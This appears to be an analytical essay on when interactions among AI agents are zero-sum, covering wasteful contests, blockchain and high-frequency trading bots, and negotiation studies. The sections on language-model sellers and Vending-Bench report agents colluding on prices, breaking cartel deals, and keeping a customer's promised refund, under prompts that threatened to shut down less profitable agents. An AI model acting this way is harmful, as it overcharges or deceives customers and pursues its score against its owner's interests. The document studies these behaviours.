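Someone who favors worst-case play can still accept that pure conflict is rare, because a guarantee, like insurance, is useful even if the danger seldom arises. The disagreement is about how likely an agent is to meet a hostile partner and how much it loses by assuming that every partner is hostile.

Suppose a fraction *h* of the agents Alice might meet always hoard and the rest always share. As before, sharing is better for her only if her partner's chance of sharing is above 2/3, so *h* has to be below 1/3. At *h* = 0.1, she averages 3.6 by sharing and 2.9 by hoarding. At *h* = 0.5, she averages 2 by sharing and 2.5 by hoarding. So worst-case play can be the right choice for Alice even if half of her potential partners always share.

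When a friendly agent hoards out of caution and her partner shares, she gets 1 less than if she had shared, but her partner gets 4 less. If all the friendly agents hoard, each gets 2, whereas each would average 4(1 − *h*) if they all shared. Sharing is therefore better for them as a group whenever *h* is below 1/2. But when *h* is between 1/3 and 1/2, each has a reason to hoard even though they would all do better if they all shared.

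Alice also can't tell a hostile partner from a cautious one, because both hoard. If every agent assumes the others are hostile, they all hoard, and none of them finds out that the assumption was wrong. Commercial pressure may make this more likely. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that developers have financial incentives to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit, as well as friendly.

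Repeated meetings make it much less risky to test whether a partner can be trusted. Suppose Alice and Bob play ten rounds, and a friendly Bob shares in the first round and then copies whatever Alice did in the previous one. If Alice does the same, she gets 40 with a friendly partner and 18 with one who always hoards. If she hoards throughout, she gets 21 with the friendly partner and 20 with the hoarder. Sharing first therefore risks 2 for a chance to gain 19, which is worthwhile unless more than about 90% of her potential partners are hostile. This reasoning fails if a single betrayal could ruin her, for instance by exposing her owner's passwords.

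### Contests that use up the prize

So far, the zero-sum model has been either right or too pessimistic about the total payoff. It is too optimistic when agents use up resources to compete for a fixed prize. In the market for computing time, each agent paid its bid to the provider, so lower bids only shifted money from the provider to the agents. Now suppose the bids are burned, so that nobody receives what the agents spend, as when they run processors around the clock to be first to find something.

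As in that market, suppose an agent's chance of winning equals its bid divided by the sum of the bids. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. The equilibrium is the same as before, because an agent doesn't care where its bid goes. Each of *n* agents bids *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*² for a prize worth *V*, so together they burn

*V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

If the prize is worth 2, two agents waste 1 competing for it and keep 1 between them. Ten agents waste 1.8 and keep 0.2, or 0.02 each. Drawing lots would give them the same chances of winning and waste none of the prize.

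As in the earlier game where two agents could send each other results, a zero-sum model can predict the agents' choices here and still get the total wrong. If each of two agents handed its bid to the other instead of burning it, their payoffs would always add up to *V*, and both would bid as before. But with a prize of 2, each would expect 1, compared with only 0.5 when they burn their bids.

The waste also depends on how strongly spending affects the result. In a more general contest, an agent that bids *b* has a chance of winning proportional to *bᴿ*. If *R* is 1/2, an agent has to quadruple its bid to double *bᴿ*. As *R* grows, a slightly higher bid gives a larger advantage. In the limit, the highest bidder always wins, and the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the losers pay their bids too.

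| Effect of spending on the result | Burned by 2 agents, prize of 2 | Burned by 10 agents, prize of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (*R* = 1/2) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Proportional (*R* = 1) | 1 | 1.8 |
| Strong (*R* = 2 or more), including all-pay auctions | 2 on average | 2 on average |

The first row follows from a formula in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), which gives the wasted share as *R*(*n* − 1)/*n* when *R* is at most 1. The last row comes from *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021). To see how an all-pay auction uses up the whole prize, suppose Alice and Bob compete for a prize worth 2, and Bob is equally likely to bid any amount from 0 to 2. If Alice bids *b* in that range, she wins with probability *b*/2, so her expected gain is 2 × *b*/2 − *b* = 0 whatever she bids. The same is true for Bob if Alice randomizes in the same way. Each bids 1 on average, so together they use up 2 on average,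 the whole prize.

In some auctions, the agents together use up more than the prize is worth, for instance when they bid 1.5 and 1.8. This can't happen on average in equilibrium, because an agent that expected to lose money could bid zero. But *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests* cites experiments in which people in laboratory contests often spend more than they would in equilibrium.

Searching for a prize can cost as much as the prize is worth in the same way. *Search Contests* (2026) models *N* rivals who pay *c* for each attempt to find something good enough to win a prize of *W*. Each makes *W*/(*Nc*) attempts on average, so their expected total cost is *W*. If the prize is 100 and an attempt costs 1, five agents make an average of 20 attempts each and ten agents make 10 each. Either way, they expect to spend 100 in total and gain nothing overall. Any benefit to others from what they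 find has to be added to the total payoff.

### Bots that bid for a place in line

Automated traders on blockchains compete in this way for real money. A blockchain is a shared ledger that a network of computers updates in batches called blocks. Some blockchains, such as Ethereum, also run programs, including exchanges where people trade digital tokens. If a token's price is lower on one exchange than on another, the first trader to buy it at the lower price and sell it at the higher one keeps the difference. Traders call this arbitrage.

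For *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues monitored these bots for nine months from six computers connected to the Ethereum network. In one case, a user apparently mistyped an order and offered ten times the market price for an obscure token. Two bots noticed and sent 85 bids in about 13 seconds, raising the fees they offered to have their trades processed first. The winner made about $267 and paid a fee of about $5. The network also processed the losing bot's trade, which failed, and charged that bot roughly 30% as much. Daian and colleagues therefore describe the bidding as a variant of an all-pay auction in which losers pay only part of their bids.

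Daian and colleagues asked whether competition had made arbitrage zero-sum or negative-sum for the bots. Some contested opportunities brought the winner no profit or a loss. But across nearly 139,000 arbitrage trades, contested or not, the winning bot's median profit was 65% of its revenue. That figure is probably too high, since it leaves out fees for failed trades. It is still far above the zero profit that a full all-pay auction would leave, partly because most opportunities had only one bidder. Daian and colleagues also suspect that some bots held back from outbidding each other.

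Most of this spending went to the miners, who ran the computers that assembled the blocks, so high bids mainly moved money from the bots to the miners. The waste was the computing that the failed trades used.

### Blocks full of failed attempts

That waste became much larger on newer, cheaper networks. Base, Optimism and Arbitrum are rollups, which process transactions separately and record summaries on Ethereum. They don't show pending trades to the public, and their fees are often below a cent. Bots there send a stream of transactions without first looking for an opportunity. Each transaction checks prices when it runs and trades only if the trade would be profitable.

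Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, measured how much computing work arbitrage bots used on three rollups in the first quarter of 2025. The bots' share was 51% on Base, 55% on Optimism and 7% on Arbitrum. Of the bot transactions that contacted an exchange, only 6.3% on Base and 12% on Optimism led to a trade, compared with 95.8% on Ethereum itself, where bots usually find a profitable trade before submitting it. The bots paid less than a quarter of all fees on the rollups, despite using more than half of the computing work on Base and Optimism.

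*First-Spammed, First-Served* (Gogol, Schneider and Tessone, 2025) examined transactions that failed outright on five rollups. The failure rate rose from about 5% to over 10% after a March 2024 change made rollups much cheaper to use, and about 80% of the failures were attempted trades. The bots rarely offered extra fees for priority and instead sent duplicate transactions. A higher fee helps little when a block takes a quarter of a second and a rival's transaction arrives slightly earlier.

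Wang, Saraf and colleagues modeled how many attempts to expect in *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026). Suppose an opportunity worth *r* appears at a random point among *S* attempts, and the next attempt in line captures it. There are *S* + 1 places where it could appear, and the bots miss it only if it comes after their last attempt. They capture it with probability *S*/(*S* + 1), so each attempt earns *r*/(*S* + 1) on average. If an attempt costs *k* and anyone may enter, bots keep adding attempts until this equals *k*, which gives

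*S* = *r*/*k* − 1.

If the opportunity is worth 10 and an attempt costs 0.1, bots make 99 attempts and pay 9.9 in fees. If an attempt costs 0.5, they make 19 attempts and pay 9.5. The higher fee hardly changes what the bots spend, but it cuts the computing work by about four fifths. At most one attempt captures the opportunity, so the work on the others is wasted. If the operator keeps the fees, the real losses are this wasted work and the payoffs of users whom the bots crowd out when blocks are full.

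Data from Base broadly fit this model. As Base expanded its capacity between March 2024 and June 2025, speculative bots' use of it grew 184-fold and all other use grew 11.4-fold. Base introduced a minimum fee in December 2025 and raised it in steps. The bots' share of total use fell from 27% to around 10% by the end of February 2026 and stayed mostly below 10% from March to June. Their use rebounded after two of the five steps. Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute the rebounds to volatile prices, so the fee may not explain the whole decline. Their bot figures also include successful transactions, because they count every transaction sent to a suspected bot.

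Some of this activity helps other traders, because arbitrage keeps prices on different exchanges in line. But one successful trade is enough to correct a price. *SoK* (2026), a survey of this kind of trading, defines spam as transactions whose removal from a block would not change the final balances or stored data. Failed attempts fit that definition, but the network still has to process them.

### The speed race in stock exchanges

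Stock exchanges reward speed in a similar way. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied exchange data recorded to the millisecond. They found that prices that move together over periods a person would notice don't move together over a few milliseconds. When one price changes, the fastest trader can profit from another that hasn't yet caught up. Everyone may see the same news at the same time, but the exchange processes orders one by one, so somebody must be first. Budish and his coauthors argue that the resulting profits drive a "never-ending socially-wasteful arms race for speed".

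Their data show that the opportunities exist but not who competes for them, because ordinary market data leave out failed orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used London Stock Exchange messages that include them. The sample covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. The researchers found about one race a minute for each of the largest stocks, typically lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

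The average race was worth only about half of the smallest possible price change, but together the races are worth an estimated $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. For other traders, they act like a tax of about 0.5 basis points, or $5 on a $100,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing the races would make it 17% cheaper to buy and sell without moving the price.

The $5 billion is the size of the prize, not the amount wasted. In a proportional contest, six equal firms would spend five sixths of the prize competing for it, but real firms differ and the study didn't measure their spending. The waste also depends on what the firms buy. Fees paid to an exchange for faster access are a transfer, while building a faster cable uses labor and materials that could have gone elsewhere. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) also reports that defenders of high-frequency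 traders say these traders make markets more efficient and easier to trade in.

Most of the bots in these studies are specialized programs that follow trading rules, not language models. A race of a few millionths of a second is over long before a language model could produce a word. We therefore can't infer from these studies how language-model agents would behave in a contest. But the studies do show that a fixed prize, open entry and cheap attempts can lead automated agents into spending that benefits nobody. A language-model agent could join such a race despite being slow, by writing a specialized program and running it.

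## Whose payoffs have to be counted?

When two agents lower their bids for computing time, they save money and the machine's owner loses it. This can raise the total payoff if we count only the agents, leave it unchanged if we also count the owner, and lower it if we count customers as well.

### Lower bids for the same machine

In the proportional market described earlier, two agents each valued the whole resource at 2. Each got half of it whether both bid 0.5 or both bid 0.1, but the operator received 1 at the higher bids and 0.2 at the lower ones.

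Suppose the operator could spend 0.8 on extra capacity and rent it at cost to outside customers, who would value it at 1.2. The operator can't borrow, so it can afford the capacity if the agents bid high and its revenue is 1, but not if they bid low and its revenue is 0.2. The customers therefore gain 0.4 when the agents bid high and nothing when they bid low.

| Whose payoffs we count | Total if both bid 0.5 | Total if both bid 0.1 | Change |
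|---|---|---|---|
| The two agents | 1 | 1.8 | +0.8 |
| The agents and the operator | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The agents, the operator and its other customers | 2.4 | 2 | −0.4 |

Yao and colleagues ran the game without the extra customers, using agents based on Gemini Pro. Agents told to maximize their payoff in the current round settled on bids of 0.5. The researchers then gave the agents ten rounds and explained that everyone would save money if they all cut their bids by the same factor. They also suggested signaling this with a low bid and punishing anyone who took advantage. Over repeated trials, the agents' combined payoff rose almost to its maximum.

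Yao and colleagues describe this as cooperation that maximizes social welfare, but their measure of welfare adds up only the agents' payoffs. It is highest when bids are close to zero and the operator gets almost nothing. They also cite Johari and Tsitsiklis's proof that selfish bidding can waste up to a quarter of the best total, but that total is the value agents get from the resource, without subtracting what they pay. By that measure, two agents who value the resource equally waste nothing at either bid.

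Bidders in an auction can also gain at the seller's expense. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both. The highest bidder won and paid its bid. Some pairs were told that lower bids mean lower payments, and others that higher bids win more often. If the item is worth 10, the first group kept an average of 2.3 per pair and the second 0.12. The seller got the rest, so the total was 10 either way.

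When we count everyone's payoffs, payments cancel out, so the total can change only if people use more or less of something, do more or less work, or if a good goes to someone who values it more or less. The right group to count depends on the question. An investor in the two agents may care only about the first row of the table, while a public authority has reason to look at the last row. If one company owns both the agents and the machine, the bids only move money between its own accounts.

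### What price-fixing costs buyers

Price-fixing can lower the total because some buyers stop buying. Suppose two sellers offer the same good, which costs them nothing to make. If they bring *Q* units to market in total, the price is

*P* = 12 − *Q*.

A seller who offers *x* units while the other offers *y* earns *x*(12 − *x* − *y*), which is highest when *x* = (12 − *y*)/2. This holds for both sellers when each offers 4. They sell 8 units at a price of 4 and earn 32 together. The buyers also gain 32, because the units are worth between 4 and 12 to them, or 8 on average, and they pay 4 for each.

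If the sellers collude to maximize their joint income, *Q*(12 − *Q*), they offer 6 units between them at a price of 6. They now earn 36, and the buyers gain 18.

| | Price | Sellers | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers compete on quantity | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Sellers collude | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| One seller breaks the agreement | 4.5 | 33.75 | 28.1 | 61.9 |
| Sellers set the price too high even for themselves | 9 | 27 | 4.5 | 31.5 |

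When the sellers collude, they gain 4 and the buyers lose 14, so the total payoff falls by 10. Most of the buyers' loss is a transfer to the sellers, because the buyers pay 2 more for each of the 6 units they still buy. The total falls by 10 because nobody buys the other two units any more, which are worth 5 each on average and cost nothing to make.

Breaking the agreement raises the combined payoff of sellers and buyers. If one seller keeps to its 3 units, the other earns most by offering 4.5. The cheater's income then rises from 18 to 20.25, its partner's falls to 13.5, and the buyers gain about 10. The two sellers together lose 2.25, so counting only their payoffs would make the total appear to fall.

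### Language models as sellers

In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested whether language models reach high prices without being told to collude. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profits from the previous 100 rounds, and could leave notes for itself. The agents didn't know the demand formula and couldn't communicate with each other.

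Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price (the equilibrium price when the game is played once) was 1.47, while a single owner of both firms would have charged 1.92. The researchers made 21 runs with each of two sets of instructions. The stated goal in both sets was high long-run profit, but one also included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually means more sales. Agents with this reminder charged an average of 1.69. Those without it charged substantially more, sometimes above 1.92, and earned close to the highest possible joint profit.

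In this market, raising the price from the competitive level to 1.92 increases the sellers' combined profit by about 23 per round. Buyers lose about 39 by the standard formula for this kind of demand, so the total payoff to sellers and buyers falls by about 16.

The agents seem to set high prices partly to avoid a price war. Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war, and resumed the run. The agent then set substantially higher prices. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the instructions without the reminder. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive level.

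Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing up the products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two firms choose how much of two goods to produce for 50 rounds. One firm could make the first good for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. They tested six models, always pairing a model with itself: o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Many divided the market, and a few also cut production enough to hurt buyers. In one run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one good, and the buyers' surplus was about 73% of its competitive level. Firms that left a market never returned, even though returning would have been profitable in the short run.

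This run harmed buyers but hardly changed the total. If each firm kept the good it made more cheaply, Lin and colleagues' demand and cost figures imply that buyers lost about 737 per round and sellers gained about 705. The total fell by less than 1% because the firms saved money by no longer making anything at the higher cost. If both goods had cost 50 to make at either firm, specializing would have saved nothing, and full monopoly pricing would have gained sellers 278, cost buyers 972 and reduced the total by 694. Those amounts are in the same proportions as in the example with 4, 14 and 10.

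### Replications and failures

*Institutional AI* (2026) used Lin and colleagues' market with newer models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash). According to Lee's (2026) summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

Lee adapted Fish and colleagues' pricing game to four sellers. The models were the cheapest from four companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano), with reasoning at the lowest setting. Lee tried 11 combinations, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds, scaled to 100 potential buyers.

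| Sellers | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 32.6 | 102.0 | 134.6 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 80.4 | 36.0 | 116.4 |
| Four Claude | 70.6 | 49.9 | 120.5 |
| Four Gemini | 67.3 | 23.5 | 90.8 |
| Four DeepSeek | 43.9 | 86.1 | 130.0 |
| Four GPT | 25.5 | 29.0 | 54.5 |
| One of each | 33.5 | 97.8 | 131.3 |

The Claude sellers came closest to ordinary collusion, gaining 38 compared with the competitive benchmark while buyers lost 52. The GPT sellers hurt both themselves and the buyers. Their prices kept drifting and averaged 2.62, well above the monopoly price of 2.05, so many buyers left and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. Someone who saw only their low profits might mistake this for fierce competition.

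Four of the 20 Gemini runs failed in a similar way. Gemini agents always opened at a price of 3.00, and in these runs they kept that price, each earning less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium.

With one seller of each model, half of the runs ended near the competitive outcome. But mixing models didn't always help buyers. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together earned 76.4, more than four Gemini sellers or four Claude sellers did. The model that kept the price up didn't necessarily earn the most, either. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, and the DeepSeek sellers earned more. Lee points out that if an authority looks for the seller that led prices upward, that seller may be the one that profited least.

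*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that high prices depend on who is competing. Its agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Two sellers told to maximize long-run profit charged 22% above the competitive price. The gap fell to 10% when one of them was told to maximize short-run profit instead, and to 7% when one had less information about past prices. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely lowered prices, which were still 21% above the competitive level.

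Adding sellers lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, from 36% above the competitive level with three long-run sellers to 11% with four and 3% with five. But Lee's four Claude sellers charged over 40% above their competitive level, so having four sellers doesn't by itself protect buyers.

The way a firm sets up its agent can also affect prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where all buyers go to the cheapest, in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. Agents that saw a raw record of recent rounds, including the rival's prices, and set a new price every round could keep prices high against each other. Other agents saw only a summary of their own past profits and periodically updated a strategy that gave a probability for each possible price. When these agents played each other, prices moved toward the competitive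 level.

In this market, the sellers' joint profit rises in proportion to the gap between price and cost, which implies that buyers purchase the same amount at any price up to the ceiling. High prices therefore only move money from buyers to sellers. If buyers bought less as prices rose, as in the *P* = 12 − *Q* example, high prices would also reduce the total payoff.

Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. The agents' intent to cooperate matters in law, but buyers lose the same amount at a given price whether or not the agents intend it.

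### Vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has agents run a simulated business in which they decide much more than a price. In Vending-Bench 2, each model starts with $500 and spends a simulated year buying stock, setting prices and answering customers. Its score is its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run vending machines at the same location and can send each other messages, goods and money.

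Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 across five single-agent runs, according to Futurism. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes how the model agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar, then kept the money, reasoning that every dollar counted. In the Arena, the model fixed the price of bottled water with a rival.

Keeping the refund is constant-sum in money, since the customer loses exactly what the agent saves. A high water price can also lower the total payoff if some customers go without water. The agent's bank balance rises in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the agent created payoff, took it from someone or destroyed some of it.

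GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed in an Arena round in July 2026 and finished with about $7,400, $7,000 and $3,200, according to TechFeed. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes one of their deals. All three were buying drinks at $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. In the earlier example, breaking the agreement helped buyers a lot because the price fell from 6 to 4.5. Here buyers saved only a cent per drink, so the price cut mainly moved sales from the other two machines to Sol's.

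TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also joined or proposed such agreements and broke 11 of them, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. It noted that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against it, but later proposed price floors and dividing up the products. Over six Arena runs, it paid customers only $8.54.

Models differ in how often they fix prices. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, but less than earlier models, and also performed worse on the benchmark. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price-fixing in an Arena match with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

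A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a lower total payoff. An agent that refuses to fix prices may earn less while its customers gain more than it gives up. The published balances leave out the customers' payoffs, and the customers are simulated, so we can't calculate the total for these markets as we can for Lee's.

### The agent's score and its owner's gain

An AI agent usually acts for a person or company, which economists call its principal. The agent's objective may only approximate what the principal wants. If an agent earns its principal $10, the total gain is $10, and adding the agent's score would count that gain twice.

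An agent can raise its score while making its owner worse off. In the *P* = 12 − *Q* example, collusion raises each seller's income by 2. Suppose the authorities catch price-fixers one time in ten and fine each seller 30. The expected fine is 3, so each owner loses 1 on average, but an agent scored on sales income still gains 2.

The owner may not want to fix prices. Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4, through ChatGPT, whether it would lead a user to collude with other sellers, and it answered that it wouldn't. Several merchants could therefore hand their pricing to such models in good faith and still end up charging their customers too much. They may not notice this from their results either. In Project Deal, people whose agents got worse prices didn't notice.

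Scoring agents by rank can move an agent's interests even further from its owner's. The web page *Andon Labs* quotes the instructions given to Claude Mythos Preview in the Arena, which included a threat to shut down all but the most profitable agents. An agent trying to outrank the others might spend $10 to make a close rival lose $50. Its rank could improve, but its owner would be $10 poorer. The two owners together would be $60 poorer, which would reduce the total payoff unless somebody else received the money.

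Agents that buy for people can fail them too. *Institutional AI* cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. Suppose such an agent pays 12 for a product that the buyer could have had for 10, because the platform listed the more expensive offer first. The buyer loses 2 and the seller gains 2. If the agent instead picks a product that costs just as much to make but is worth 5 less to the buyer, nobody receives that 5.

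## Do AI agents themselves treat the total as fixed?

People often assume that a total is fixed when it isn't, an error negotiation researchers call fixed-pie bias. *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) defines it as assuming that the other party's interests are directly opposed to one's own when they aren't. *Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) distinguished two forms of the error, which appeared to be unrelated.

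The first form, the fixed-sum error, keeps agents from seeing useful trades. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), which trains language models to negotiate, includes a case where two agents, here called Alice and Bob, divide three books, a hat and two balls. Alice values each book and each ball at 2 and the hat at 0. Bob values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and each book at 0. If Alice takes the books, Bob takes the hat and they take a ball each, both get 8. If they swap the books and the hat, both get 2. So the total can range from 4 to 16. But if Alice assumes that Bob values everything as she does, she will think the total is 10 however they divide the items, and she will have no reason to look for a trade.

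In the second form, the incompatibility error, negotiators fail to see that they want the same thing. Suppose Alice and Bob both want delivery on Monday, but each assumes that the other wants Friday. They may compromise on Wednesday, which neither wanted. *Mythical Fixed Pie* (2017), a teaching article, describes a simulation by Leigh Thompson in which both negotiators preferred the same outcome on two of eight issues. In 39% of pairs, they failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two.

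Having a stake in a negotiation seems to make compatible interests harder to see. In *They saw a negotiation*, observers with no stake were more likely than the negotiators to notice them. Negotiators can also correct this error during a negotiation. Thompson and Hastie found in *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990) that what mattered was whether negotiators dropped their mistaken beliefs early.

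### Testing agents for the error

We can look for the same error in an AI agent by asking what it believes about its partner, examining its offers, and calculating the joint gains it missed. None of these is conclusive alone, because an agent's stated belief may not drive its offers, and an agent that knows a better deal exists may still fail to find it.

Issues on which both sides want the same outcome are especially informative, because selfishness can't explain a failure to choose that outcome. If both agents want Monday, a selfish agent only has to ask for it and its partner will agree.

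In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 160 negotiations between language-model agents. Each pair negotiated a job offer or a supply contract with five issues and five options per issue. Each agent had a private table showing how many points every option was worth to it. On one issue, both agents scored highest with the same option. Two other issues each mattered more to one agent than to the other, so the agents could gain by trading concessions.

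The agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time. The researchers knew both tables, so they could compare each deal with all 3,125 possible contracts and with the average of those both sides would have accepted.

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable contract |
|---|---|---|
| No Pareto improvement possible | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Share of the available joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Missed the option that both sides wanted | 76.6% | 75.2% |

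The agents did slightly better than chance on joint value but no better than chance on the shared interest. People seem to do better, although the comparison is rough because the tasks differed. The 39% in Thompson's simulation implies that pairs missed each compatible issue between about 20% and 39% of the time.

The chance-level result also leaves the cause unclear. The agents may have paid the shared issue little attention. If both had firmly believed that they disagreed about it, they would probably have settled in the middle and missed the best option almost every time. When Li and colleagues asked afterward which issues were compatible, the agents identified the right one only 36.9% of the time. A reader model that hadn't taken part in the negotiation did about equally well, at 35.0%. So taking part doesn't seem to be why the models miss shared interests, as it is for people.

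Another test points to a different cause. The researchers gave a model its own points table and the transcript of a negotiation it hadn't taken part in, then asked what mattered most to one of the negotiators. The model answered correctly 66.6% of the time when its table matched that negotiator's priorities, but only 51.6% of the time for the same transcript when its table had different priorities. The model was partly projecting its own preferences onto the negotiator. Alice made the same mistake when she divided the books, hat and balls, which made the total look fixed to her.

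Agents that understood their partners better reached only slightly better deals. In the half of the negotiations where the agents understood each other best, they lost 20.0% of the joint value, compared with 21.3% in the other half. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents their partners' preferences. The agents described these preferences accurately in their reasoning, but this didn't reliably get them better deals. They often offered what the partner wanted without asking for what they valued most in return. Requiring them to state such a trade before each offer didn't make the final deals more efficient either.

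So a missed gain doesn't prove that an agent thinks the total is fixed. Li and colleagues also tested only two model families, using invented contracts, and one model answered all the questions about beliefs.

### Larger tests of negotiation

In other experiments, too, agents make deals easily but miss much of the available gain. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which covers 160 negotiation tasks, Claude came close to the highest possible total in 21.2% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%.

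In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, agents lost surplus mainly through delay. They closed 98.9% of deals and, ignoring delay, achieved 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. But they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideally rational bargainers, and each round of delay reduced a deal's value. After this reduction, the agents achieved only 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for the rational bargainers. Agents could make this mistake because they treat the surplus as fixed while they haggle, or because they recognize that delay shrinks it but misjudge when to accept.

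*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament of about 120,000 negotiations between GPT-4o-mini agents. Participants from more than 50 countries wrote the agents' instructions. In job and rental negotiations, where the sides could trade concessions, agents with warmer instructions created more joint value, mainly because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth had no significant effect on joint value, and agents with more dominant instructions earned more for themselves but created less joint value.

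The instructions with the best overall results told the agent to plan before negotiating, which included working out what its counterpart might want. That agent ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and the 93rd for its own share. Since every agent used the same model, the differences came from the instructions. The tournament didn't test what the agents believed about the total, so we can't tell whether the best instructions corrected a fixed-pie bias or improved the agent's planning in general.

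The very poor results in Li and colleagues' experiment may not apply to every current model. In *PieArena*, Zhu and Cui (2026) found that a leading model did as well as trained students or better on cases from business-school negotiation courses. Prompting the agents to think in terms of shared intentions helped weaker models a lot but the best models only a little.

### Bidding with and without a hint

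Yao and colleagues conclude that language-model agents tend to cooperate when they play many rounds and know that the game isn't zero-sum. In the bidding game described earlier, two agents share a resource in proportion to their bids, and each values the whole of it at 2. Lower bids help the agents at the operator's expense. Agents told to maximize their payoff in the current round bid 0.5 each, which is the Nash equilibrium. Agents that played ten rounds with a hint about lowering their bids together came close to the highest combined payoff.

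Agents given the long-run goal without the hint recognized that the game was repeated, but they experimented little and changed their actions very slowly. Their behavior depended on where they started.

In one run with the hint, the first agent bid 0.1 and the second 0.2. The first agent got only a third of the resource, but its payoff was 2/3 − 0.1, or about 0.57, compared with 0.5 at equilibrium. It kept its bid at 0.1, reasoning that the other agent would see this and match it, which would give each a payoff of 0.9. An agent that thought the total was fixed would have had no reason to expect this.

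But the hint had already explained most of this reasoning, and it also told the agents to aim for low bids and to match a partner that did the same. The result is good evidence that agents can follow a cooperative strategy when someone describes it to them, but much weaker evidence that they would find one themselves, because agents with the same long-run goal and no hint moved so slowly. Agents can sometimes find such a strategy in other games, though. The GPT-4 sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment reached high prices without instructions to collude.

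Yao and colleagues' second game shows more about what the agents wanted. Two agents each choose a quantity to produce. An agent that chooses *x* while the other chooses *y* gets

*x*(15 − *x* − *y*).

In equilibrium, each agent chooses a quantity of 5 and gets a payoff of 25. If each chooses 3.75, both get about 28.1. In one run, both agents started at 5, and then the first cut its quantity to 4, which lowered its own payoff to 24 and raised the other's to 30. The other agent then cut its quantity too, and by the fifth round both had reached 3.75.

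Yao and colleagues infer from these choices how much weight, *θ*, an agent gives to the other's payoff. Producing slightly more changes the agent's own payoff at the rate 15 − 2*x* − *y* and lowers the other's at the rate *y*. An agent that balances the two effects has

*θ* = (15 − 2*x* − *y*)/*y*.

This is 0 when both choose 5 and 1 when both choose 3.75. So by the fifth round, the agents acted as if they cared about each other's payoffs as much as their own.

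In another test, cooperation didn't last. The agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in the next-to-last round, which gives a *θ* of 0.6, and in the last round it chose the quantity that was best for itself alone, so *θ* fell to 0. An agent that valued its partner's payoff for its own sake would have had no reason to stop cooperating. This pattern fits a selfish agent that knows the total can grow and cooperates only while its partner can still reward or punish it.

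Cooperation also broke down in larger groups when the agents could see only the sum of everyone's actions. An agent needs only this sum to calculate its own payoff, so Yao and colleagues suggest that concern for fairness made the agents behave erratically when they couldn't see individual actions. The explanation could also be strategic, because if one of five agents breaks an agreement, the others can't tell from the sum which one to punish.

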